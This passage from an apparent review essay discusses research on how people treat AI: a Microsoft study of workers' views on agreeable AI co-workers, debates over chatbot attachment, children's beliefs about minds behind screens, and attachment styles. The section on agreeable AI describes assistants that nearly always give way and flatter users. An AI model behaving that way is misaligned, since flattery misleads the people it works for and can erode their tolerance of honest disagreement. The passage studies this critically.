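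The week-long study was also partly artificial. The researchers assigned the arguments, and the extension suggested replies suited to a human partner, so it is not surprising that participants argued with the companion as they would with a person. The researchers also didn't measure how readily participants anthropomorphise, which might have shown whether people who lecture a companion see more of a mind in it than people who give it instructions.

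### Agreeable AI at work

A machine that nearly always gives way might also change how people react to disagreement from one another. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues interviewed 22 Microsoft employees, chosen to vary in profession, experience and use of AI. One expected that people who are used to agreeable AI would want the same smoothness from colleagues, so that "ordinary disagreement may be experienced as rudeness".

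One employee predicted this, but the researchers did not test it. The MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle has a similar worry about private life. In an interview with Hayes (2026), *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, she says that people start to judge their interactions with people by what a chatbot can deliver. A company could test the idea by giving some employees an assistant that tends to agree with them and others one that challenges them, then asking both groups months later to rate the same objection from a colleague.

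The Microsoft researchers also surveyed 1,534 of the 20,000 employees they had invited. About half rated how important various qualities were in a human co-worker, and the rest rated the same qualities in an AI. Resistance to flattery mattered more to those rating an AI. "I don't need a lap dog or yes man!" one employee wrote. But the survey measured preferences rather than behaviour, and employees may find it harder to welcome criticism at work than to say they want it.

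People who rated an AI also said how much working with AI had felt like working with a co-worker. This is close to a teammate model, though it does not measure dispositional anthropomorphism. Those who found it more like working with a co-worker put more weight on qualities such as care and encouragement in an AI. They did not reliably differ from others in how much they valued a group of qualities that included expertise, availability and not simply agreeing, so seeing AI as a colleague need not mean wanting it to be agreeable.

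The interviews contain a few cases of friction. An AI told one employee that they had spent a long time on the same project and asked whether they wanted to try something else. The employee thought this was "rude and aggressive", although the AI had not disputed any facts. Another employee said that when an AI admits a mistake, "you're still a little frustrated, but it's okay". Both remarks would sound natural if said about a person, but two remarks can't show how often employees react this way.

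AI also causes disputes between people, which experiments with one person and one machine can't detect. In 165 of the 991 usable answers to the survey question about good and bad practice in sharing work done with AI, respondents objected to colleagues who treated the machine's answer as final. One employee found it insulting when a colleague used an AI's legal analysis to argue with them in their own field. Such conflicts over professional standing can arise even if neither person thinks the AI has a mind.

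All of this evidence comes from one company that sells AI, and most of the employees surveyed used AI several times a day. The setting is still useful because they had real deadlines and would have to answer for mistakes.

### Attachment to chatbots and children's beliefs

Psychologists disagree about whether long use of chatbots produces attachment. In the strict sense, an attachment is a lasting bond with someone a person turns to for safety and is distressed to be without, like a small child's bond with a parent. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that covered 12 studies. The review concluded that people can form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct addiction. The reviewers instead describe a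 wide spectrum of involvement.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School thinks attachment theory explains people's relationships with AI companions. He argues that these bonds are rooted in the psychological systems that govern how people give and receive care, according to a description of his 2026 working paper in HBS AI Institute's *Future Proof with AI*. Some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*, and this supports his view. Distress at a loss is a sign of attachment, but people also mourn cancelled television series. The case would be stronger with evidence that users turn to their companions when afraid and cope better because of them.

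Some of the disagreement is about what "attachment" means. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines it as a one-way emotional bond, which is a much easier standard to meet than a mutual one. Researchers at Waseda University have built a questionnaire that applies attachment theory to AI, but Neuroscience News cautions that their results do not show that people are forming genuine attachments. A questionnaire can show that someone wants reassurance from a chatbot without showing how deep the bond is.

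Turkle also warns that AI is affecting how children learn to tell people from objects. Kitson (2026), in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, describes interviews in which parents said their children firmly believed that somebody was behind the screen. According to MIT's announcement of Turkle's book *Artificial Intimacy*, adults who use chatbots heavily "don't fare much better".

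The interviews are a reason to investigate, but they can't establish that chatbots are the cause. They record what parents think their children believe, and parents who agree to talk about this may be more worried than most. Video calls also give children good reason to think that phones have people in them. According to the three-factor theory, young children see minds in things more readily than adults do, and they did so before there were chatbots. To show that chatbots delay children in learning the distinction, researchers would have to question the children themselves and compare those who use chatbots with those who don't as they grow up.

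The review and the warning conflict less than they seem to, because believing a machine is a person and caring about it don't always go together. A child may believe there is a person in the tablet but not mind when someone switches it off, and an adult may grieve for a companion she knows is software.

Well-informed adults can also see a mind in a machine. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick describes how the biologist Richard Dawkins, who keeps up with the philosophy of consciousness, spent hours talking to Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Claude said it did not know whether it had an inner life. Dawkins, impressed by its response to his unpublished novel, told it that it was conscious whether or not it knew it. He trusted its judgement of his novel more than its doubts about itself. One man's conversations prove little about other people, but a short experiment could easily miss this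 kind of selective trust.

Researchers who measure users' traits have mostly measured attachment style, meaning how securely or anxiously someone relates to other people. In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions*, Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven undergraduates and found that students of every style valued talking to ChatGPT without being judged. Securely attached students used it to supplement the support they already had from people.

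PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* reports that Heng and Zhang linked anxious attachment to problematic use of chatbots. They also examined whether the tendency to anthropomorphise, the trait of most interest here, moderated that link. But problematic use is not the same as overtrust, since someone may talk to a companion half the night and still not believe what it says about medicine. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a short companion video did not increase reliance, but months with a real companion still might.

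Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, found that the way people converse with ChatGPT can reveal their attachment style, even when they only want information or help with homework. Other researchers could study trust in a similar way by giving regular users the IDAQ, collecting their chats with permission, and picking out the checkable answers. They could then see whether people who readily anthropomorphise accept more wrong answers than others do, and what they write when they disagree.
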